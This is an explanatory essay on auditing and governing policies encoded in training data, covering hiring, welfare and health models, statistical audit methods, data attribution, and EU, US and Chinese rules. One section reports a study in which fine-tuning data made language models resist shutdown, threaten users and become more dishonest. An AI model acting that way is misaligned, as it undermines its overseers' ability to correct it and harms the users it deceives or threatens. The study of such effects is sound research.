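Because a closing gap can hide harm, an audit has to compare each group's results with what they would have been without the data change, as well as comparing the groups with each other. Whether or not the law requires an audit, an organisation that has kept its original records can make that comparison by training the model on both versions. For Jane's company, the audit would go in this order:

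1. Write down the intended effect and who might bear the cost. Jane might write that the people selected should have at least three more years' experience on average than before, and that younger applicants and people with career breaks could lose. She also writes down how large a loss would make the company reconsider. If she waits for the results, she can always find a measure on which the policy passes.
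2. Keep the original table and a log of every change. Each entry gives the record, the old and new values, the rule behind the change and the person who approved it. D-BIAS keeps a log of edits automatically, but most scripts for relabelling don't. Jane also sets aside unedited test records at this stage.
3. Train the same model on both tables, with the same columns and settings. If training involves chance, she trains several models on each table, because two runs on identical data also differ. A difference between the tables means little unless it is larger than that.
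4. Compare selection rates and error rates for every group, and for combinations of groups. Both models should pick the same number of people from the same pool. Otherwise the model that accepts more people will seem kinder to everybody.
5. Test both models on fresh cases, meaning people who applied after the training records ended.
6. Repeat the comparison at set intervals once the model is in use, and whenever the applicants or the decision rule change.

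An organisation can easily lose the comparison between a model and human screeners at the last step, as Amsterdam did in its welfare project. During the live pilot, in which the bias changed direction, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, as Lighthouse Reports notes. The city could have kept a comparison by leaving a random tenth of applications to caseworkers.

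### What counts as a right answer

Jane needs to test the new policy against either fresh judgements made under the new rule or real outcomes, not against the company's old hiring decisions.

A quicker method is to have recruiters make new judgements. They read applications without knowing which model picked whom and decide, using the written rule, who should have been selected. If each model picks 200 people and 140 of them are on both shortlists, the recruiters only have to read the other 120 applications to find out which shortlist contains more suitable people. They also have to read a random sample of the applicants neither model picked, because an audit of only the selected people can count false alarms but can't estimate how many suitable people the models missed.

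Real outcomes, such as who is still doing well after three years, are better evidence of whether the policy was a good idea. But they take years to arrive, and they also have the selective labels problem, because they are recorded only for people who were accepted. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) showed that a model can pass a fairness test on such records and fail the same test on everyone who applies.

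Suppose groups A and B each include 100 applicants who would repay a loan. The old lender ranked people by the same score that the new model uses but was stricter with B, so it lent to 80 of these applicants in A and only 40 in B. The company now sets cut-offs that accept 90 per cent of the known good borrowers in each group, so the two groups look equal in the records. But the new model accepts only 72 of the 100 in A and 36 of the 100 in B, because everyone the old lender rejected scores below the new cut-offs.

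If the lender has the details of all its applicants, even without their outcomes, it can reduce this error by weighting the recorded borrowers, the standard correction for selective labels, and recalculating the error rates. In Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan data, cut-offs chosen without such a correction were always harsher than necessary on the disadvantaged group. To learn about the kinds of people it never lent to, the lender would have to accept a few of them at random.

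Auditors also have to decide which errors matter most. Amsterdam chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation can harm people who have done nothing wrong. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered a measure of efficiency. In a hospital, the main harm may be a missed illness, so the false negative rate matters more. Jane's company should probably look first at selection rates, since its policy concerns who gets through, and then at how many suitable people in each group it turns away.

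### How many cases the audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a data change has raised a minority's false negative rate from 30 to 36 per cent, about the rise that Ionescu and colleagues found in their simulations of reweighting. Healthy people tell it nothing about missed illness, so only true cases count. If it tests each model on a separate sample of people, the number of true cases it needs in each sample is

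n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which means that a change with no effect would still appear to have one in 5 per cent of audits. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With rates of 0.30 and 0.36, the answer is about 960 true cases for each model. If 13.5 per cent of the group has the illness, the hospital has to test about 7,100 group members to find them, and another 7,100 for the other model.

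Testing both models on the same people needs far fewer. Suppose that for every 100 people with the illness, the results are:

| | Edited-data model finds the illness | Edited-data model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model finds it** | 62 | 8 |
| **Original model misses it** | 2 | 28 |

The original model misses 30 people and the other misses 36. For 90 of the 100, the two models give the same answer, so it doesn't matter whether the sample happens to contain unusually easy or difficult patients. The whole difference comes from the ten people on whom the models disagree. If d is the share of true cases on which they disagree, the formula becomes

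n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two models disagree on 10 per cent of true cases (d = 0.10), the hospital needs about 210 true cases, or about 1,560 group members. If they disagreed on 20 per cent, it would need about 430 true cases, or 3,200 members. Even if the models' mistakes were unrelated, testing both models on the same 960 true cases would be enough, half the total needed with a separate sample for each model.

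Ionescu and colleagues tested their models in pairs. Each simulated test set had 3,000 people, including about 81 minority members with the illness, so the average harm was around five more missed people per test set. A hospital with one test set of that size could easily overlook this harm. The researchers had 3,000 test sets, enough to make even negligible differences statistically significant, so they judged each difference by its size.

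Checking many groups produces more false alarms. If Jane tests 20 separate groups at the 5 per cent level and the policy has affected none of them, the chance that at least one will appear to be affected is 64 per cent. She could test each group at the 0.25 per cent level instead, but would then need almost twice as many cases to keep the same power. This is another reason to name the likely losers in advance, so that she can concentrate on those few groups and treat a surprising result elsewhere as a reason to collect more cases.

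### Checking groups that overlap

A list of groups can miss people who belong to two of them. Suppose a hospital's model gives 400 patients a risk score of 0.3, and these are the numbers who turn out to be ill:

| | Over 50 | 50 or under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 45 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| **Men** | 15 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| **Total** | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

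The score is calibrated for patients overall, because 30 per cent of those with a score of 0.3 are ill. It is also calibrated for women, men and both age groups, but it badly understates the risk for women over 50 and for younger men.

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, which can be very long and include overlapping groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error for one group as

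sum over scores v of: (share of all people who are in the group and have score v) × |v − the group's actual rate at that score|

Each group's error is its share of the population multiplied by how far off its scores are, and the multicalibration error is the largest of these. If these 400 patients were the whole population, women over 50 would be a quarter of it and their scores would be off by 0.15, so their error would be 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.0375.

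The formula multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so the error can be low even when the model seriously harms a small group. If the model is wrong by 50 percentage points about 1 per cent of the population, the error is only 0.005. An auditor should also report the gap within each small group.

Correcting the groups one at a time doesn't work well when they overlap. Raising the scores of women over 50 also changes the average for all women and for everyone over 50. There may also be too many groups to list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of every group that a small decision tree could pick out from patients' records. A typical algorithm searches for a group and a score where the predictions are wrong, corrects them, and searches again until it finds no large error.

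This takes a lot of data. For ordinary calibration, or for a fixed set of groups, the number of cases needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as many. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that when the number of groups can grow as the precision increases, the number of cases needed grows with the cube, so halving the error can take eight times as many. Even a fixed set can require many cases, since ten overlapping groups can divide people into as many as 1,024 combinations. These are worst-case results, and a real hospital may need less data.

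Auditors also face a computational problem. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that measuring an existing model's multicalibration error can be harder than training a new multicalibrated model, and auditors usually have to examine a model someone else has finished. In practice, they can check a manageable list of groups and combinations, but they can't rule out errors in the rest.

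Like other checks against the label, multicalibration can't reveal that the label itself is wrong, as it was in the health-care score that predicted costs.

### Tracing a prediction back to the records

If an audit finds that the edited data have harmed a group, the organisation will want to know which records caused the harm. Data attribution estimates how much each training case contributed to a prediction. The most direct method is to delete one case, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Jane could do that for each of her 4,000 applicants because her model is small and trains quickly, but a company can't retrain a language model millions of times.

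Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In the form used by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training case z on a test case z′ is

influence = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how much a slight change to each number in the model would change the loss on a case. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. Roughly, a training case gets a high score if learning from it also improves the model's answer to the test case. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is reasonable for a small logistic regression but usually false for a neural network.

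Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well such scores find the right records. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training text, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. They could then check how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question had the property.

Results varied widely. For the rule behind "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences were of the right kind. For the choice between "himself" and "herself", the best figure for the largest model was 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. For facts, such as which country a capital city belongs to, the best figures were 35 per cent in one collection of text and 26 per cent in Wikipedia.

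Many of the other sentences were relevant. In the Wikipedia test, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for instance Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. The model may have learned partly from such indirect evidence. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, so it may not be possible to trace what a model learned to a short list of records. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the method could do better or worse on larger ones.

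Which training examples an auditor identifies as influential also depends on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, some the model's internal activity, and others only the wording or meaning of the text. Agreement about which examples mattered was moderate among methods of the same kind and low between different kinds, where it also varied with the task. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that earlier studies found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks, and that storing the gradients takes a lot of memory.

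The larger difficulty with a policy written into data is that the edit changes many records together. Removing one relabelled applicant may have almost no effect when dozens of similar ones remain, so attribution can't replace training on both versions of the table. It is more useful for listing suspect records. Jane could restore their original labels, retrain, and see whether the harm disappears.

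### Working out what a set of decisions values

An organisation may also want to know what priorities its decisions imply overall. If a programme favours one kind of family, its designers may care more about those families, or those families may simply benefit more. Blumenstock, Bjorkegren and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a way to separate the two explanations. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households from 1997. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) revised the analysis in the published version, *What Do Policies Value?*

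Suppose a grant would raise one family's spending by 20 pesos and another's by 10. If officials rank the two families equally, and spending is all they care about, they are treating a peso for the second family as worth two for the first. The full method works in the same way with more outcomes. It describes the value of enrolling a household as

value = w × (b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + b₃Δ₃ + a)

The three Δs are the programme's predicted effects on the household's consumption, its children's sick days and their missed school days. Each b is the value placed on the corresponding effect, a is the value of giving the money regardless of its effects, and w is the extra weight given to that type of household.

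The first step is to estimate the effects. PROGRESA made this possible because officials had chosen at random which villages would join first: 320 began in the summer of 1998 and 186 had to wait until 2000. The second step is to find the values of w, b and a that best reproduce the programme's actual ranking of 7,767 households. The results are on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.1 means about 10 per cent more and −0.1 about 10 per cent less:

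| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight in 1999 | Implied weight in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 |
| Income (per unit of log income) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than others, but they also gained more from the programme. After adjusting for those larger gains, their implied weight is slightly lower than other households', so the high ranking doesn't show a preference for them. The government changed the scoring formula in 2003, and the implied weight became slightly positive.

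The negative figure for 1999 is less certain than the general pattern. The 2022 version estimated that the weight was 11.7 per cent lower and stated that indigenous households "were in fact assigned a lower welfare weight", but the published version concludes only that the programme didn't give them a higher one. Its checks support this caution, because measuring consumption in pesos instead of logarithms makes the weight positive, though still much smaller than the ranking suggests.

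The method also works in reverse, starting from priorities and finding who would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that a programme aimed only at school attendance would have favoured richer and smaller households, while one aimed only at consumption would have strongly favoured indigenous households. An organisation could run this check on an edited dataset before using it, to see whether a reasonable goal leads to an unwanted ranking.

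The method requires an estimate of who benefits, ideally from an experiment. Analysts also have to name characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but that officials wouldn't value in themselves. For PROGRESA, they used details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Omitting a characteristic that officials did care about can distort the result. If officials favour one race and the analysts leave out race, the result may look like a preference for the income level common in that race. The method can also work with yes-or-no decisions instead of a full ranking, though less precisely.

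Jane has no experiment that shows how much each applicant would contribute to the company. She can still produce a simpler version of the first column by fitting a model to the new selections and calculating how many years of experience make up for a lower college rank. If the answer is half a year, a manager can probably see that something has gone wrong. But this would tell her only how the policy ranks people, not whether the ranking reflects their likely performance.

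### Why reading the examples is not enough

Jane's model can learn only about applicants, so she knows roughly where to look for side effects. Fine-tuning a language model on one subject, however, can change its behaviour on others. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list several cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Training on code with security flaws made models behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Anthropic linked a dataset about business skills to increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7.

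Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets with side effects of this kind, including resisting shutdown and threatening the user. Many of the datasets look like ordinary training data.

The researchers then tested whether experts could predict the effects by reading the data. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read several datasets and chose, from a list of eight behaviours, one that they thought training would encourage. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most datasets encourage several behaviours on the list. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time.

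Those scores give credit for naming any behaviour that the dataset encourages. On the harder task of naming the main one, the experts scored 21 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing, and the language model scored 57 per cent. The experts typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset, so a careful reviewer might do better with more time. The study also can't show how common the problem is in ordinary training data, because the researchers sought out datasets whose effects are hard to predict. Many of the effects were modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers trained the model again. But the experiment is good evidence that a dataset can pass an expert's inspection and still change a model in an unwanted way.

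Reading the data can still catch wrong answers and examples that break the policy. A strong language model can also read it and suggest which side effects to test for. The organisation then has to train one copy with the new examples and one without, as Jane does, and compare them, including on subjects unrelated to the policy. A third copy, trained on harmless examples in the same format, would supply the comparison missing from the study of gender-bias training in small models. The organisation should also repeat the training, since an effect may appear in one run and not in another.

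A developer should run these tests on the model it plans to release. In Ye and colleagues' study, 72 per cent of the datasets also had their effect on all five of the other models tested, which suggests that the cause lies mainly in the data. For the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, the figure was only 53 per cent. Testing a smaller, cheaper model can give early warning of a problem, but a good result doesn't show that the larger model would pass. No set of tests can cover every possible behaviour, so monitoring has to continue after release.

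### When the auditor can't see the groups

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and many organisations don't record race, disability or parenthood. Jane could read a few hundred CVs and add a column for career breaks. A company could ask applicants to give more private facts to an independent body, which would match the answers to the model's decisions and report only totals. People who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, so the totals may not represent all applicants.

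Another option is to guess people's groups from information such as names or postcodes. This tends to make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose two groups are the same size, the guess is wrong for 20 per cent of each, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. Each guessed group is then 80 per cent one group and 20 per cent the other, and a real gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. If the mistakes are related to the decisions, the apparent gap could be too large or too small.

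An auditor can also search for errors among groups defined by the recorded columns, as multicalibration allows. For example, the search could reveal that the model does badly for part-time workers in one district. It wouldn't show whether most of those workers belong to a particular ethnic group, and it would miss any harm that the recorded columns don't reflect.

Sometimes the organisation has the information but can't share it. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents, but European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the analysts designed tests for the city to run on its own computers. The city returned the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for groups defined by eight characteristics: gender, being under 30, under 40 or under 50, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood and part-time parenthood. The results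 covered three sets of applications and the model before and after reweighting.

From such counts, an analyst can calculate any of the usual error rates, including ones the organisation didn't choose. This is how Lighthouse Reports was able to examine the effect on parents. But separate totals for women and for parents can't show how the model treated mothers. Analysts have to request that combination, so they need to think of it in advance or be able to make further requests.

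The arrangement also depends on trust, because the city could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city couldn't recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report. Keeping the exact data, code and settings, as in the second step of Jane's audit, would make such problems less likely. Outsiders could also include some invented applications whose correct totals they already know, to check that the organisation has run the tests properly.

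Even totals can reveal private information when a group is very small. If only two applicants in a district are full-time parents and the report shows that the model flagged both, anyone who knows them learns something about their applications. The organisation may have to withhold the figures for such groups or combine them with others. Unfortunately, Ionescu and colleagues found the greatest harm from reweighting in small groups.

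## Who may write the policy and what the law allows

An audit can show what an edit to the training data did, but not whether the person who made it had the authority to make it. If Jane's company wrote "at least five years' experience" into its hiring rules, a manager would have to sign the rule, a lawyer would probably read it, and applicants could find out about it. Jane can change who gets hired by moving a slider, without any of these checks.

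Governments have had this problem with ordinary software. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. They had in effect changed the state's policy without the notice and public comment that a new regulation needs. An expert could read that code and compare it with the law, but a policy spread over thousands of relabelled cases is much harder to find.

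### Treating an edit as a policy decision

One remedy is to give such edits the paperwork of a written rule. For Jane's edit, a single page would do:

- Owner: the head of recruitment. Jane can say whether the edit worked, but not whether the company should prefer experience.
- Reason: new projects need people who can work without supervision.
- Approval: the names of those who agreed, including someone asked to speak for younger applicants and people with career breaks.
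- Expiry date: two years from now, unless the owner renews the policy.

The expiry date matters more for data than for most rules, because weights calculated from an old table can overcorrect when the applicants change. It also has to cover the trained model, because deleting the column of weights doesn't change a model that has already learned from them.

Requiring approval for every edit would hold up routine data work. Data scientists merge categories, fill in missing values and drop incomplete rows all day, and no committee could approve each step. Exempting corrections and requiring approval only for edits that encode a policy would help, but a routine step can also change who gets a job. Dropping every applicant with a gap in their employment dates, for example, would remove most people with career breaks.

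The company could use the audit's comparison of two models to decide which changes need approval. If 198 of the 200 people picked are the same with and without the change, it can usually go ahead with a note in the log. If only 140 are the same, the owner has to decide. The comparison takes minutes for a small model. A company that fine-tunes a large language model can't retrain it for every new example, so it would have to approve the written policy and check the examples in batches.

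### Letting affected people set the goal

A manager's approval still leaves out the people the policy affects. The best-known attempt to include them is *WeBuildAI*, published in 2019 by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues. They worked with a nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations serving people in need. For each donation, an algorithm had to recommend a recipient, weighing driving distance against need.

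Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and software used their answers to build a model of each person's preferences. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the recipients. The algorithm then combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives recipients more points for a higher place.

Suppose there are three recipients, X, Y and Z, and each model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Three models rank them X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 6 points and Y gets 7, so Y receives the food even though most models put X first. Choosing a voting rule is therefore also a policy choice, and this rule favours options that few people strongly oppose.

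Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues report that the method made the process fairer and improved the distribution of food. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's staff had made decisions. But the study covered one small organisation that wanted the help. Somebody also has to decide whom to invite and how much each group's votes count.

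For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and mathematics. However, the researchers edited the statements into usable principles, and the participants could not make Anthropic adopt the result.

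Hiring is harder because the people with the most to lose are future applicants, and nobody can invite them yet. Past applicants could stand in for them. Current employees are a poor substitute because they already have jobs, and in Jane's case many of them would benefit from a preference for experience.

### People in the loop with aims of their own

Participation brings in people because their aims may differ from the organisation's. That difference is a problem when an elected government has set the goal and an official is supposed to carry it out. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines this conflict in an example employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend training courses to job seekers. The service's leaders choose the algorithm to serve social goals, but caseworkers make the final decisions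 and may have other priorities or not know what the leaders wanted.

In an experiment on 506 Boston housing records, the researchers expressed an organisation's values as two weights. One set how strongly a model should avoid favouring areas by their share of Black residents, and the other did the same for their property tax rate. The researchers found that a wide range of other weights led to the same decisions in at least 99 per cent of cases. They conclude that a reviewer who overrules even a few decisions can make the organisation's values less clear. One could also conclude that the choice between those weights hardly matters for these data, since the decisions are nearly the same.

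In their other, more worrying finding, a simulated reviewer corrected the model's decisions to match the recorded answers, and the results moved away from the organisation's values because the records were biased. An honest expert who relies on past outcomes can therefore undo a policy without meaning to.

These reviewers act on one case at a time, whereas someone who edits training data changes every later score. The organisation therefore has more reason to check that the editor understands its aims. The number of changed selections measures how much is at stake, but someone has to ask the editor to explain the changes to learn the reasons for them.

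### European rules on training data

An unlawful policy remains unlawful even if a manager signs it or participants vote for it. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates training data for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for harmful biases and take steps to correct them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's purpose.

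Jane's flipped labels look like errors if the Job column is meant to record whom the company hired, but they can be correct if her documents define the column as "should be hired under the new policy". Article 10 doesn't forbid an organisation to encode a policy, but it requires assumptions to be stated, so encoding one without saying so is risky. Jane's company would be both a provider and a deployer under the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses a system.

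None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 10 would have started to apply to hiring tools.

| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, benefits and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
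| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems in use before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. It's unclear whether retraining on a newly edited table would count as such a change.

The exception for sensitive data, by contrast, already applies. European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, which makes it hard to find out whether a model treats people differently on those grounds. Article 10 originally let providers of high-risk systems use these data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council replaced that paragraph with a broader version in a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to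 other AI systems and models. They give the example of tools that assess applications for permits or licences. The Commission had proposed to allow such processing where it was "necessary", but lawmakers restored the requirement that it be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

An organisation that uses the exception has to meet six conditions:

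1. Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, for instance by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
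6. It records why it needed them.

These conditions make good auditing harder. An organisation that deletes its ethnicity column after reweighting would have to collect the information again to check a year later whether the weights have started to overcorrect. The ban on access by others also prevents the organisation from giving the records to an outside auditor under this exception. The auditor would have to send tests for the organisation to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

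Sex, age and nationality aren't on the list of sensitive data, so an employer can reweight by sex without using Article 4a. But being allowed to process data doesn't make it lawful to favour a group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference that could be outweighed by an individual man's circumstances. A fixed set of weights can't take those circumstances into account, although a recruiter who reviews the model's choices might.

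### Reweighting by race or sex in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment is intentional unequal treatment. Disparate impact is a neutral practice that hurts one group more than another without sufficient justification.

Jane's preference for experience doesn't use any of those characteristics, so it isn't disparate treatment on its face. It disadvantages younger applicants, but the federal law on age discrimination protects only people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. Some states protect younger workers too.

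Relabelling by sex is much more contentious. Suppose groups A and B in the table of 100 applicants are men and women. The method changes the labels of six men to rejected and six women to hired, and the number of changes is based on the applicants' sex.

The argument that this is disparate treatment starts with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In *Ames* (2025), the court confirmed that majority groups have the same protection as minorities. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, goes further, arguing that even a race-neutral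 step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms "the members of the racial group who are balanced down". On that view, an employer could break the law without using the race column.

The case on the other side also draws on *Ricci*. The firefighters had already taken their exam, but the court said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Editing a table before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. The relabelled men are past applicants, and the edit takes nothing from them. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argued that removing bias from a model needn't count as a preference, since nobody is entitled to the advantage that a biased model would give them.

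Some preferences are also lawful. In *Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. In *Johnson* (1987), it let a county consider sex when it promoted a woman into a job category that employed no women. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings may have undercut these cases, but the court hasn't overruled them.

None of these cases involved training data, and the technical design could matter a great deal. If the model takes sex as an input, the weights for the 100 applicants can give a man and a woman with identical records different scores, which is hard to call equal treatment. A 1991 amendment also bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. If a hiring model counts as such a test, it forbids both separate cut-offs and Bandi and Bertsimas's practice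 of standardising scores within each racial group. If the company uses sex only to calculate the weights and then removes the column, identical applicants get identical scores. The employer still faces the objection to its purpose but has a better defence.

Written reasons also matter because they are evidence of purpose. A health system that stops predicting cost because cost is a poor measure of illness has a neutral reason, even if more Black patients benefit. A memo that justified the same change by citing a desired racial share would help a plaintiff. Some companies may respond by writing less down, but then they would be unable to prove a lawful reason either.

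### What has changed in disparate-impact enforcement

Since 2025, federal agencies have largely turned against disparate-impact liability:

- In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to stop enforcing it, as HR Dive recounts in its report on a later Labor Department rule.
- On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal money, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The Transportation Department did the same on 10 June 2026, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports, and the Labor Department followed in July.
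- On 30 June 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it had withdrawn its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, as described by Paretti and Goldstein, in *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action*.
- The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on the effects of hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

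The June opinion gives the legal reasoning for the changes in employment. It calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Under those guidelines, an employer whose selection method hurts one group more than others must show that the method predicts or reflects job performance. One type of study used to show this has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The Office of Legal Counsel would ask only whether the method reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the particular method caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

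On that reading, Jane's company could defend its preference for experience with little more than a sensible explanation. But the opinion doesn't bind courts. The National Law Review points out that disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, which an agency can't repeal. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs may still sue. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the opinion ignores more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

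An employer that finds a gap between groups now risks a lawsuit from rejected applicants over the impact if it leaves the gap alone, and a government claim of intentional discrimination if it reweights by race or sex to close it. The safest repairs are those the employer would have reason to make even if it had never compared the groups, such as replacing a label that measures the wrong thing. Checking for gaps is still worthwhile, because the opinion accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

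### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

The US government also requires the language models it buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral, under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule covers a policy written into training data, but the order applies only to federal purchases.

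Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply the order and gives them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every seller of a language model has to provide an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. If an agency needs more, it can ask what the developer did in training that affects accuracy, what its filters block, how it tested for bias and whether it changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. Vought's guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

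Agencies don't have to ask for the training data, and the guidance tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical details where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Seeing the data might not show agencies how a model will behave, since the experts in Ye and colleagues' study poorly predicted the effects of datasets they could read. Tests of the model's answers would be better evidence.

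Neutrality is also a policy that somebody has to define. The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. A developer that removes examples written to reduce stereotypes is changing its training data to suit a government's view, just as the developer that added them was following its own. A company could use the exception for judgements that users can readily see by publishing the principles on which it trains a model, but the guidance doesn't say how visible they have to be.

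### China's standards for training data

China regulates the contents of the dataset itself. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", use lawful sources of training data and give annotators clear, specific instructions. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical requirements for these duties. National standards on AI services, training data and annotation took effect in November 2025. The standards are formally voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to comply because they must pass a government review before launching a public chatbot.

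The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Some are familiar elsewhere, such as discrimination and breach of privacy. Others are political, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Developers have to check for these risks at several points:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing a source | Don't use it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
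| Checking the whole training set by hand | Sample at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must pass |
| Checking it with software | Sample at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must pass |
| Labelling for safety | At least one reviewer approves every label |
| Testing questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Testing questions the model should answer | It refuses no more than 5% |

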